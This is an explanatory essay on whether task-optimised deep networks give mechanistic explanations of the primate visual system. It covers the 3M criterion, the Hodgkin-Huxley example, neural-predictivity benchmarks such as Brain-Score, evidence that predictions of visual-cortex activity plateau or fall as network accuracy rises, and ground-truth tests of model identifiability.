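# What task-optimised networks and mechanistic models show about how a system works

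## What does it mean to explain a system by its mechanism?

Neuroscientists build models of brains whose inner workings they only partly understand. A task-optimised network is an artificial neural network trained to do a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph, without using data from inside the brain it is later compared with. In a mechanistic model, the builders intend the parts and relations to correspond to parts and causal relations in the system they want to explain. Task-optimised networks now predict the activity of visual neurons well enough that Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, take that success for granted and ask whether a model that predicts a system also explains how it works. (A DNN, or deep neural network, has several layers between input and output.) Much the same question arises for trained AI systems, whose builders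 can inspect every component and still struggle to explain the behaviour.

Even in simple cases, we can predict something without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a flagpole. Its height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is no part of the reason the flagpole is that tall. Similarly, a good model of a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise but doesn't explain why the sun comes up.

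### Parts, activities and organisation

In neuroscience, explaining how something works usually means describing its mechanism, which consists of the system's parts, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce a phenomenon together. Philosophers word this definition in several ways. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* counts this version among the most cited.

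Their standard example is how one neuron signals another. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells must lie close together and the steps must happen in order. If nobody can say what happens at a step, the explanation is incomplete, even if the other steps fit the data well.

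Neuroscientists often write their models as equations, and an equation alone does not show which of its symbols stand for real things. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) therefore proposed the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It requires the model's variables to correspond to identifiable components of the target mechanism, to what those components do, or to how they are arranged. Where the model makes one variable depend on another, there must also be a causal relation between the matching components. A model that fails this test may still describe and predict the phenomenon, but on Kaplan and Craver's view it does not explain it.

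The parts described in a model can also be plausible but wrong. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls a model how-possibly if its parts and activities would produce the phenomenon if they existed, and how-actually if they do produce it. For example, a slide rule multiplies numbers using logarithmic scales, which is one way multiplication could happen but not how most people do it. How-plausibly models fall in a range between the two, and are more or less consistent with what researchers already know about the components.

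Craver's main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The total current I through the cell membrane is the sum of a term for the membrane's capacity to store charge, a potassium current, a sodium current and a small leak. The quantities n, m and h change with voltage and time, and they give the pulse its shape. Hodgkin and Huxley chose these quantities and their exponents to fit the measurements. They had a picture in mind, in which three particles had to move across the membrane and a fourth could block the sodium flow, but they warned readers that the fit was no evidence for this picture and that "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted just as well.

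Work on the membrane's components turned the picture into an explanation. Over the following decades researchers isolated, sequenced, imaged and altered the ion channels, and blocked them with drugs. Parts of the 1952 equation turned out to match features of the channels, though imperfectly and, in Craver's judgement, by luck. Philosophers still dispute whether the equation alone explains anything. But according to *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), all sides agree that the same equation is a mechanistic model once one reads its variables as subunits of the channels.

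### Where a model's numbers come from

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a label. The weights determine which label a photograph gets, but a large network has far too many for anyone to choose by hand, so a training program sets them. It starts with random weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats the cycle many times. After training, the network's builders can print out every weight and still have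 little idea how it gets its answers.

A task is one possible target for training a network. Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* describes vision research in which researchers train networks on labelled photographs and use brain recordings only afterwards, to choose among the trained networks. To build a data-fitted model, by contrast, researchers adjust its parameters until it predicts recordings or behaviour of the system itself. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted a handful of curves this way, and researchers now fit networks that predict a retinal cell's firing from a film.

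The numbers in a model can also come from measurements of the system's components. A component-constrained model bases some or all of its parts on the real ones, using data such as the electrical properties of single cells or the wiring in a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Cao and Yamins discuss one example, a model of the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cell type in the cortex. The model divides the cell into many electrical compartments and is based on painstaking measurements of how such cells respond.

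Hybrid models are common. A team may take the wiring from a connectome and train the unmeasured connection strengths on a task. Even an ordinary task-optimised network for vision is weakly constrained by anatomy, since it tends to have roughly as many layers as the brain pathway has areas. To compare its units with neurons, researchers must fit another set of weights to recordings.

The source of a model's parameters affects how much reason there is to believe that the model matches the brain, but it doesn't settle whether the model is mechanistic. A network trained without brain data might still match the brain part for part, and a model built from measured wiring might get wrong a cell property that is essential to how the circuit works.

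### Two boxes that multiply

Two sealed boxes each have two dials that run from 0 to 9 and a display that shows the product. The first box contains a table of 100 products, one for each pair of digits, and a pointer that moves to the right cell. The second contains a running total, an adder and a counter. With the dials at 7 and 8, it starts from zero and adds 7 repeatedly, counting each addition, until it stops after the eighth at 56. A timer in each box holds back the answer for one second.

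Both boxes give the right answer for all 100 inputs, so a complete record of their inputs and outputs would not be enough to tell which box is which. This is an example of underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several different mechanisms equally well. More of the same evidence would not help, since there are only 100 inputs to try. A third device that predicted all the answers would not help either.

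The two boxes produce different errors when a part is damaged. Erasing the cell for 7 × 8 in the first box makes that answer wrong and leaves the other 99 correct. The second box has no part that serves 7 × 8 alone. If its counter stops one step early, 7 × 8 comes out as 49, 3 × 2 comes out as 3, and all 81 pairs that contain no zero give wrong answers. If the counter works but the adder cannot carry from units to tens, the box shows only the last digit of each product. This makes 58 answers wrong, including 7 × 8, which comes out as 6, but 2 × 3 is still correct.

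An intervention is a deliberate change to a part, made to see what depends on it. Here it distinguishes the boxes, and the pattern of errors also shows what the broken part had been doing. Craver gives the same test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism, which is to alter or remove the component and observe the behaviour of the whole. For example, blocking a neuron's sodium channels with a drug changes the rising phase of the action potential. He adds the reverse test, in which the experimenter drives the whole system, for example by injecting current into the cell, and observes the part.

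One intervention may still leave several candidates. A smaller table could store 55 products and use a single cell for both 7 × 8 and 8 × 7, and an experimenter who erased that cell and then checked only 7 × 8 would mistake it for the table with 100. A mechanism's by-products can also help to identify it. Without the timers, the adding box would have taken longer for larger multipliers, and timing it would have revealed its method. Neurons have by-products too. When a sodium channel opens, a very small electric charge shifts inside it. The shift apparently contributes nothing to the nerve's signalling, but every serious model of the channel has to reproduce it.

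In living systems, a good predictor can also be mistaken for a cause. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, gives the example of L-dopa, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but also causes headaches and involuntary movements. A learning algorithm could use these side effects to predict how much a patient will improve, because the drug causes both the side effects and the improvement. A painkiller would remove the headache but not the improvement, so a prediction based on the headache would fail, whereas the link between dopamine and the symptoms should persist. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers therefore treat a causal relation as a predictive relation that persists under intervention. The essay notes that even a causal relation of this kind does not identify the mechanism, which requires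 measuring and manipulating the component processes.

Interventions also have limits. Some parts may matter only in combination, and even ten parts can be disabled in 1,023 different combinations. According to the essay, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Experiments on artificial networks have also shown that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong units. A change in behaviour after damage is therefore good evidence that the behaviour depends on the damaged part, but weaker evidence about what that part does when intact.

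### Do deep networks meet the standard?

Sceptics can first reply that, unlike neurons, the units of a deep network do not fire in pulses or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and that they get their weights by a procedure few biologists believe the brain uses. On a literal reading of 3M, these differences seem enough to rule out deep networks as mechanistic explanations of the brain.

Cao and Yamins think the literal reading of Kaplan and Craver's requirement would also rule out ordinary experimental descriptions, since every experimenter leaves things out. A laboratory that averages a neuron's pulses into a firing rate, and then describes that rate as a weighted sum of inputs followed by a threshold, already uses the abstraction that network builders start from. So they keep the requirement and add two conditions that determine which abstractions are acceptable, calling the result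 3M++.

The first added requirement is that the model must run, meaning that it must produce the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails this requirement because it cannot take in pixels and produce a label. Running the model checks that the modeller has not left out something the behaviour depends on.

The second addition concerns the matching of parts. In the later visual areas no two monkeys have neurons that pair off one to one. To predict a neuron in monkey T from recordings in monkey S, researchers commonly use a linear mapping, a weighted sum:

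t(x) = a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + … + a_M s_M(x)

Here t(x) is the neuron's response to image x, the s terms are the responses of M neurons in the corresponding area of the other monkey, and the a terms are fitted weights. Cao and Yamins propose that the kind of mapping that relates one animal to another should also relate the model to an animal. A stricter standard would rule out one monkey as a model of another, while a looser one would admit models that share only their output with the brain. One example is a network with a single enormous layer, which can provably approximate anything a many-layered network computes. Such a network might run, but no mapping that works between two monkeys would turn its single layer into a sequence of brain areas.

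The standard excludes some models that predict well. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the electrical behaviour of the compartment model of a pyramidal cell, and it did so accurately on new data. Cao and Yamins reject it as a mechanistic model of the cell because its layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell and its weights don't correspond to molecules. For a similar reason, they reject networks that predict the folded shapes of proteins. But they accept, with reservations, that networks trained to recognise objects are mechanistic models of the ventral visual pathway, the chain of brain areas that primates use for the same task. The layers run in the same order as the areas, and a linear mapping from each stage of the network predicts the responses of neurons at the corresponding stage of the pathway fairly well. To explain why training on a task should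 lead to the brain's solution at all, they appeal to the difficulty of the task.

The multiplying boxes show that a close linear fit means little until one knows what else the same mapping could have fitted. We can treat each cell of the 100-cell table as a unit that is on for its own pair of digits and off for every other. Some weighted sum of those units will reproduce any quantity across the 100 inputs, including the adding box's running total after its third step. A linear mapping fitted to all 100 inputs would therefore match every quantity in the adder, even though the table never adds. If the experimenter holds ten inputs back, the mapping fails on those ten, because their cells were off throughout the fitting. The mapping also fails in reverse, because no weighted sum of the adder's few quantities could reproduce 100 separate cells.

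Cao and Yamins concede part of this. When they wrote, no experiment had recorded enough neurons under the same conditions to establish that a linear mapping can match one monkey's visual areas to another's. They suspect that linear mapping is too loose in places, since it can change the share of neurons that respond to faces, which is a stable feature of real brains. The networks also leave some of the neurons' variation unexplained and mostly lack the feedback connections of real cortex. Cao and Yamins see these as faults to fix by building better models while keeping the same criteria.

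Grujičić denies that the networks qualify even as how-possibly explanations. She criticises representational similarity analysis, another common way of comparing networks with brains. Researchers show many images to both, measure how much each system's responses to every pair of images differ, and check whether the two patterns of differences agree. The result depends on how they measure difference. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a neural population's response, while Euclidean distance includes it. In an experiment she discusses on the brain's face area, correlation favoured the hypothesis that neurons there respond to one preferred view of a face. With Euclidean distance, that hypothesis did no better than the rival hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. Each measure thus picks out a different candidate mechanism, and researchers have rarely asked which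 of them matters for recognising objects. Until they do, she argues, a match cannot show that a network is a how-actually model.

Her argument against the how-possibly reading is based on how the networks are produced. A useful how-possibly model narrows the search. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of housing segregation is very unrealistic, but it isolates one factor, people's reluctance to be in a local minority, and shows what effect that factor could have. Builders of deep networks impose few biological constraints, so the solution found by training could be one of very many and gives researchers little guidance on where to look next.

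The first argument does not apply directly to Cao and Yamins, who rely mainly on linear mappings, but its central requirement still does. Someone has to show that recognition depends on the property the network and the brain share. Grujičić says the best way to test this is to alter the activity of neural populations, which is the same remedy that worked on the boxes.

Other philosophers doubt that 3M should be the test. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) analyses a mathematical model that doesn't fit the mechanists' framework. She considers it explanatory because it is a minimal model, which leaves out most of the detail of any particular system. If she is right, a network could fail 3M and still explain something. Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, think that the question of whether deep networks explain vision is ill-posed without further qualification.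 A modeller may claim that the brain shares a network's sequence of stages without claiming that it shares the network's learning rule. Critics should then test the claim about stages, for the phenomenon the modeller set out to explain.

### Prediction against understanding

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that there is a lasting trade-off between prediction and understanding. In the research she examines, the models that predict best give scientists the least understanding. This difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on a standard for mechanism. By her test of intelligibility, scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The test comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt and, before him, from physics.

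One of her cases is the motor cortex, where engineers read neural activity to move a cursor or a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction of movement, and adds up those directions, weighted by firing rate. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the arm will go down and somewhat to the left. The method also assumes that preferences are spread evenly over all directions, which is false. Recurrent neural networks, which contain feedback loops and were trained on recorded activity, later moved the cursor faster and more accurately, but their builders cannot say in words how firing relates to movement.

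Research on vision followed the same course. Early models of cells in the retina and the first visual area of the cortex summed the light in regions that excite the cell and regions that inhibit it. They predicted responses to dots and bars well, but did badly with natural scenes. A network trained on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film predicted their responses to new images. A version trained only on flickering noise did fairly well even on natural scenes.

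Chirimuuta claims that trained networks are harder to understand than the older models. The networks are new, and she grants that reverse engineering may help people learn to read them. But even if someone wrote out the full function inside a trained network, it would be nonlinear, with far more terms than the older equations, and a neuroscientist could not tell from looking at it what happens when one quantity goes up. The older models were clear because of features that also made them inaccurate, such as being nearly linear and having a simple circuit diagram. Progress in interpreting networks therefore does not refute her claim unless the networks become as easy to understand as the older models. Whether interpretability research on AI systems can produce mechanistic explanations at all is a separate dispute.

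Chirimuuta accepts that a false model can give more understanding than an accurate one, because a fully faithful model of a brain would be as hard to follow as the brain itself. This view sides with philosophers who hold that understanding a system does not require true beliefs about it. Someone who thinks understanding must rest on truth would say instead that the old models gave only a feeling of understanding, which was lost when better data arrived.

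Her argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The networks in her two cases are fitted to data to model the function that relates stimuli or movements to neural responses, and their units were not meant to represent neurons. By her own account they do not satisfy 3M, and the simple models they replaced do not give mechanistic explanations either. The trade-off is therefore between two ways of describing what neurons compute, and neither describes how the tissue computes it. She says that networks meant to represent the anatomy of the visual pathway need a different analysis, although she thinks the trade-off applies to some of that work. She also expects the trade-off in other fields, wherever a system has many nonlinear dependencies and scientists must predict its behaviour outside the laboratory, as in biological research aimed at medical treatments.

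## If a network trained on images predicts brain activity, does it work like the brain?

Most of the evidence that image-recognition networks resemble the visual system comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then fit a mapping that predicts the responses of the monkey's neurons from the activity of the network's units. The network's neural predictivity is the share of the explainable variation in those responses that the mapping predicts for pictures not used to fit it. Neuroscientists have ranked hundreds of networks by this score, often assuming that a higher score means a better account of the mechanism.

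### How to compare a network with a monkey

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, pioneered this way of testing networks against the higher visual areas. They recorded from two macaques at 128 sites in V4, an area midway along the ventral pathway, and 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the pathway's last area. The monkeys viewed 5,760 pictures, for 100 milliseconds each, of objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and angle and stood against unrelated backgrounds, so matching pixels did little to help sort them by category. The team averaged each site's firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which gave one number per site for each picture.

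The researchers then run the same pictures through the network and record the output of every unit in one of its layers. For each site they build what Yamins and colleagues call a synthetic neuron, a linear mapping like the one between two monkeys, but with the layer's units in place of the second monkey's neurons. They use regression to fit the mapping's weights so that it reproduces the site's responses to some of the pictures as closely as possible, without changing the network's own weights.

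When a layer has more units than there are pictures, as it often does, some choice of mapping weights will usually fit the recorded responses to those pictures perfectly, whatever the layer computes. Researchers therefore compress the units into fewer quantities or penalise large weights, and they score the synthetic neuron only on pictures that weren't used in the fit.

The last step is to correct for noise. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, and no model that receives only the picture can predict those differences. Suppose 60% of the variation in a neuron's responses recurs when the experimenter repeats the pictures, and the synthetic neuron predicts 30% of the total variation. The neuron's score is then 30/60, or 50% of the explainable variation. Yamins and colleagues used the median score across all sites in an area as the network's score for that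 area.

Researchers may exclude recording sites that respond too erratically. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) fitted 162 networks to IT recordings from two macaques that had each seen 22,248 pictures. It kept only the channels that repeated their responses reliably enough, which were 157 of 320 in one animal and 141 of 256 in the other. Such scores therefore describe the more reliable part of what the electrodes record.

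Brain-Score, an online benchmark with a public leaderboard, turned the procedure into a competition. The version used in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) has 2,560 pictures and recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. For the early areas V1 and V2, it has 315 images of textures and recordings from about a hundred neurons in each area. A program fits the mapping on 90% of the pictures, tests it on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times. Brain-Score reports correlations, which look higher than shares of variance. A correlation of 0.7, for example, corresponds to 49% of the variance. Researchers usually match each brain area to the layer that fits it best. Gokce and Schrimpf used recordings that Brain-Score keeps private to check that this choice had not inflated their results.

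### What the 2014 study found

Yamins and colleagues first surveyed thousands of small networks. They drew the weights at random within limits, rather than training them as is now usual, and varied 57 settings, including those limits and the number of layers. They picked 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for accurate object recognition, and found another 1,876 by searching for networks that predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

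In all three groups, the networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the networks picked at random and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy. Although the accuracy group was selected without neural data, its best networks predicted IT as well as the best of those selected for predicting it.

The team then built a larger network with four layers, choosing it for its performance on a separate set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer. As a control, Yamins and colleagues tested an imaginary observer that knew every object's category. This observer predicted IT less well than the network did and predicted almost nothing in V4, so category information alone could not fully explain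 the network's match to the brain.

From this, Yamins and colleagues inferred that pressure to recognise objects had directly shaped the neurons of the higher visual areas, and that V4 responds as it does because IT needs that input. This claim is about why the neurons have their properties, not how the tissue produces them. It also depends on the kind of network they searched. All the candidates were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image and stack the results in layers. The team chose this design because it resembles the visual pathway. They say that accuracy and layered design worked together and that neither was enough alone.

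The network failed to predict about half of the explainable variance at single sites. Yamins and colleagues suspected that much of this variance was irrelevant to recognition, because the pattern of similarities between pictures was close to the same in the predicted and real responses of the whole population. They may be right, but the gap is also large enough that the brain could be using a different mechanism from the network's.

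### The trend reverses

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks' IT scores on Brain-Score with their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The scores rose with accuracy until networks labelled about 70% of the photographs correctly, and at that point the best ones explained roughly half the variance in IT. Beyond 70%, the scores fell as accuracy kept rising, so engineers who improved object recognition were no longer producing better models of the brain as a by-product.

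Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, and submitters often don't say how theirs was made. So Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis with several hundred networks from a public library that implements a decade of designs in a uniform way. They measured accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet that five people had also been tested on. Of the networks, 111 (30%) were as accurate as people, and four, all from a family called EVA, were more accurate. But EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019 designed for phones.

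The recordings for this second analysis came from an earlier study by the same group. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used data from two monkeys that had looked at many points on each picture, so that researchers could map which parts of the picture drove each neuron. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these neurons' activity as well as one with 84.9%. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces, so the data are a narrow basis for a claim about object vision in general. But the study also found the decline in three other IT datasets on Brain-Score, across 104 networks.

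Linsley and colleagues think the more accurate networks have come to use different image features from those people use. To test this, they ran an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlighted the parts of a photograph that best revealed the object. The players agreed closely with one another. For each network, the researchers mapped how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's answer (the gradient of its decision) and correlated this map with the human map for the same photograph.

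As accuracy increased, the agreement rose and then fell, much as the neural scores had. A network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input matched best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched less well and relied more on background texture, watermarks and other cues that people mostly ignore. In the monkey recordings, too, the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

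This is good evidence that networks and people differ, but it doesn't establish that the difference caused the decline in neural scores. Both kinds of map show what matters in the picture, but two systems could depend on the same pixels and still process them differently, as the two multiplying boxes did with the same pair of digits.

The researchers also looked for a design choice that might explain the fall. They divided the networks at the turning point and used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores is associated with each factor. Among the less accurate networks, neural predictivity was related to ImageNet accuracy and the size of the training set. Among the more accurate networks, it was not related to any factor tested, including the number of layers or parameters, the diversity of the training data, and whether the network used convolutions or was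 a transformer, a design in which each patch of the image can draw on information from every other patch. Linsley and colleagues conclude that whatever made the networks so accurate is unrelated to what governs primate vision. This null result could also arise if the more accurate networks had scores too similar for any factor to stand out.

### Training networks to look where people look

The 2023 study also contains evidence against concluding from this decline that deep networks are the wrong kind of model for the visual system. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained six standard designs on ImageNet with an extra penalty, a method they call the neural harmonizer. The program computes the network's gradient map for a photograph, compares it with the human ClickMe map at several levels of detail, and adjusts the weights both to reduce the difference and to get the label right. About 200,000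 of the photographs had ClickMe maps. For the others, the program used only the label.

The harmonised networks predicted neural activity in each recorded area significantly better than the best of the 135 standard networks, and still recognised objects as accurately as before. Training without labels and training for robustness to misleading changes had not improved predictions in this way. The six designs ranged from an old convolutional network to recent ones with transformer layers, so the group argues that training data and methods are a bigger obstacle than architecture.

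A harmonised network is partly fitted to data, because people's behaviour helps to set its weights. Its training uses no neural recordings, so its better fit to IT is still a prediction. But the result doesn't support the 2014 inference that training on object recognition is enough to lead a suitable network to the brain's solution, because this network also needed data on what people look at. Networks trained directly on neural recordings are fitted to data even more and raise other problems.

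### A fall or a plateau?

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a fall. They trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions, varying the design, the number of parameters and the number of training images. They then fitted curves that relate each score S to the computation used in training, C, counted in units of ten trillion arithmetic operations:

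neural alignment: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Behavioural alignment is how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. On these curves, raising C from a million to a billion increases the behavioural score from about 0.39 to 0.60, but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46. The neural score never exceeds 0.48 on these curves, however much computation is used. All the designs approached a similar level. Networks trained without labels also levelled off, and extra training images helped more than extra parameters.

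The two results are compatible. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks mostly on ImageNet and one other collection of about 1.5 million photographs, while many of the networks in Linsley's comparison were trained on far larger collections from the internet. The fall may begin only with networks trained on those larger collections. The trend lines in the 2025 analysis also follow the best network at each level of accuracy rather than the average.

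Studies of human brain scans also point to a stall. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares a broad range of vision networks with functional MRI recordings, which measure blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Very different networks scored effectively the same. With a linear mapping, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did in almost every region. When many networks reach that level, their ranking means little and an improved network can hardly score higher. The scanner probably explains part of the contrast with the monkey data, because each point in a scan pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, which averages out differences between single cells.

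There is broader evidence that networks' predictions of brain activity stopped improving than that they got worse. The plateau appears in both monkeys and people, and with several kinds of training, whereas the evidence for a decline comes mainly from monkey recordings and from networks that differ from one another in many ways at once. The plateau alone is enough to cast doubt on the idea that getting better at the task makes a network work more like the brain. Between 2014 and the mid-2020s, networks became much better at the task, but their predictions of brain activity stopped improving.

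### Different networks with the same score

Researchers had reported ties between networks before they reported the decline. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), Storrs and colleagues compared nine network designs with scans of people's visual areas. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the scans equally well. They concluded that the designs' shared structure, a deep sequence of nonlinear filters that each cover a small region, matters more than their differences.

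Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, also found near-ties on Brain-Score. Among trained networks with very different operations, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The exception was V1, where the three best networks all belonged to a family whose first stage was designed to mimic measured properties of V1 neurons.

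Researchers have drawn conclusions about the brain's wiring from differences in such scores, and those conclusions do not always agree. Han and colleagues mention one group that argued for recurrent connections in the ventral pathway, which carry signals back to earlier stages, partly because networks with such connections predicted neurons better. Another group found that plain feedforward networks scored higher than those with branches and shortcuts, and inferred that feedforward connections are important in the brain. In a third study, of responses to faces, the model that scored best was a geometric face model whose operations have no obvious counterpart in neurons.

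An untrained network can also score well. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, convolutional networks had fairly high neural alignment before training, and training improved the scores for IT much more than those for V1 or V2. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) also compares trained and untrained networks, using human brain scans. It breaks a person's brain responses down into dimensions, which are independent patterns of variation across the pictures, and keeps those that recur when the person sees the pictures again. It then measures how well a network recovers each dimension. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights had similar overall prediction scores but recovered different dimensions.

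### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the brain's mechanism in advance, so a tie on Brain-Score is ambiguous. The networks might be equally good models of the brain, or the comparison might be unable to distinguish good models from bad ones. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a ground-truth test, in which they replace the brain with a system whose workings they know and check whether the comparison identifies it.

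Han and colleagues did this with six well-known image networks. Three were convolutional, one was recurrent, one was a transformer, and one mixed information across image patches in another way. They treated one network as the brain, recorded 3,000 of its units in each layer as it processed some 3,200 pictures of objects, and tried to predict those units' activity from each of the six. The six included a network of the same design as the target, usually trained from a different random start. With a correct design among the candidates and no noise in the recordings, the conditions were much better than in any laboratory.

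The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a different design scored highest for several layers of three of the targets. For some layers of one of these targets, ResNet18, the best predictor was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got this result from a monkey would have reported evidence of recurrence, but ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. In many other layers, the correct design's lead was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment, which is related to the representational similarity analysis that Grujičić criticises and compares the two sets of responses as wholes, without fitting weights. This method ranked the correct design first every time, though some incorrect designs scored nearly as high. How well either method distinguished between designs depended on the pictures.

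Han and colleagues had left out the noise found in real data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, included it. They worked with human judgements because realistic noise is easier to simulate in a choice than in a population of neurons. They used about 4.5 million judgements of 1,854 photographs from a public experiment in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out.

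A network makes the same choice by finding the pair it represents as most alike and rejecting the third picture. Avitan and Golan let a matrix W of fitted weights recombine the units in the network's final layer, and computed the similarity of two pictures, S, as the inner product of their recombined activities. The probability of choosing picture a from a, b and c is then:

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

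The more alike b and c are, the more likely the network is to reject a. The number T controls how consistent the network's choices are. People agreed with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time, and the researchers set T so that each network's simulated choices were as variable as people's.

The researchers first fitted a W for each of 20 networks to the human judgements. They then used one of the fitted networks to generate answers in place of the human participants. Next, they fitted a new W for each of the 20 networks, including the source of the answers, using only the simulated answers, and tested the networks on new photographs. If the method worked, the source network would predict the answers best. Each network was the source in 30 random repetitions, which made 600 simulated experiments for each of 18 amounts of data, from 50 to 4.2 million trials.

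Guessing would have found the source 5% of the time. The comparison found it in fewer than 20% of the experiments with a few thousand trials, less than half with 100,000 trials, which is already large for a study of this kind, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. When the researchers added ten more candidates, the rate levelled off near 70%. They also tried a looser test that counted a success whenever the winner was of the same broad type as the source. Even with 4.2 million trials, the winner had the same kind of training objective as the source only 73.7% of the time, and the comparison correctly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers only 70.3% of the time. A claim about mechanism would need to get that last distinction right, because it concerns how a network processes an image.

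The mistakes were systematic. One network, trained to match pictures with captions, repeatedly best predicted answers that another network had generated. Four of the 20 networks predicted their own answers so poorly that, on average, more than one other network did better.

A wrong network can beat the right one on data that the right one produced, because both are refitted to that data. Some networks represent pictures very differently from people and need a drastic W to imitate human choices. When such a network generates the answers, that W must be estimated again for its competing copy from a limited number of noisy trials. A rival that was closer to human judgement before refitting needs less adjustment and can predict the answers better. In Avitan and Golan's statistical analysis, networks were harder to identify as the source of the data when W had changed their representations more,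 or when their adjusted representations varied along more dimensions. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so the number of fitted weights was not the cause.

Avitan and Golan caution that the size of the problem in neural recordings is unknown, because these recordings contain many continuous signals rather than single choices. Their test is also easier than real research in one way, because the true mechanism was always among the candidates.

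### Why a flexible mapping discriminates worse

Two imaginary networks make the difficulty concrete. One has a unit for an object's size, s, and a unit for its brightness, c. The other has a unit for their sum, s + c, and one for their difference, s − c. A neuron in some animal fires at a rate of 2s + c. From the first network, a linear mapping gives the neuron twice the size unit plus the brightness unit. From the second, 1.5 times the sum unit plus 0.5 times the difference unit gives exactly the same thing:

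1.5(s + c) + 0.5(s − c) = 2s + c

Both networks perfectly predict this neuron and every other neuron that responds to a weighted sum of size and brightness. Their predictions agree on every possible picture, so testing them on held-out pictures can't distinguish the networks, although a held-out test was enough to expose the multiplication table. If the researcher instead had to pair each neuron with a single unit, the two networks would make different predictions, but neither would predict this neuron well.

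The range of predictions a network can produce depends on which mappings are allowed. Allowing more mappings widens the range, so it is more likely to include something close to the data, and the score rises. The ranges of rival networks also widen and overlap more, so fewer predictions are unique to one network. A good prediction may then be partly due to the mapping. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (2021) replaced the weighted sum with a second trained network, which predicted V4 and IT considerably better from the same image networks. Newer image networks still had no advantage over older ones.

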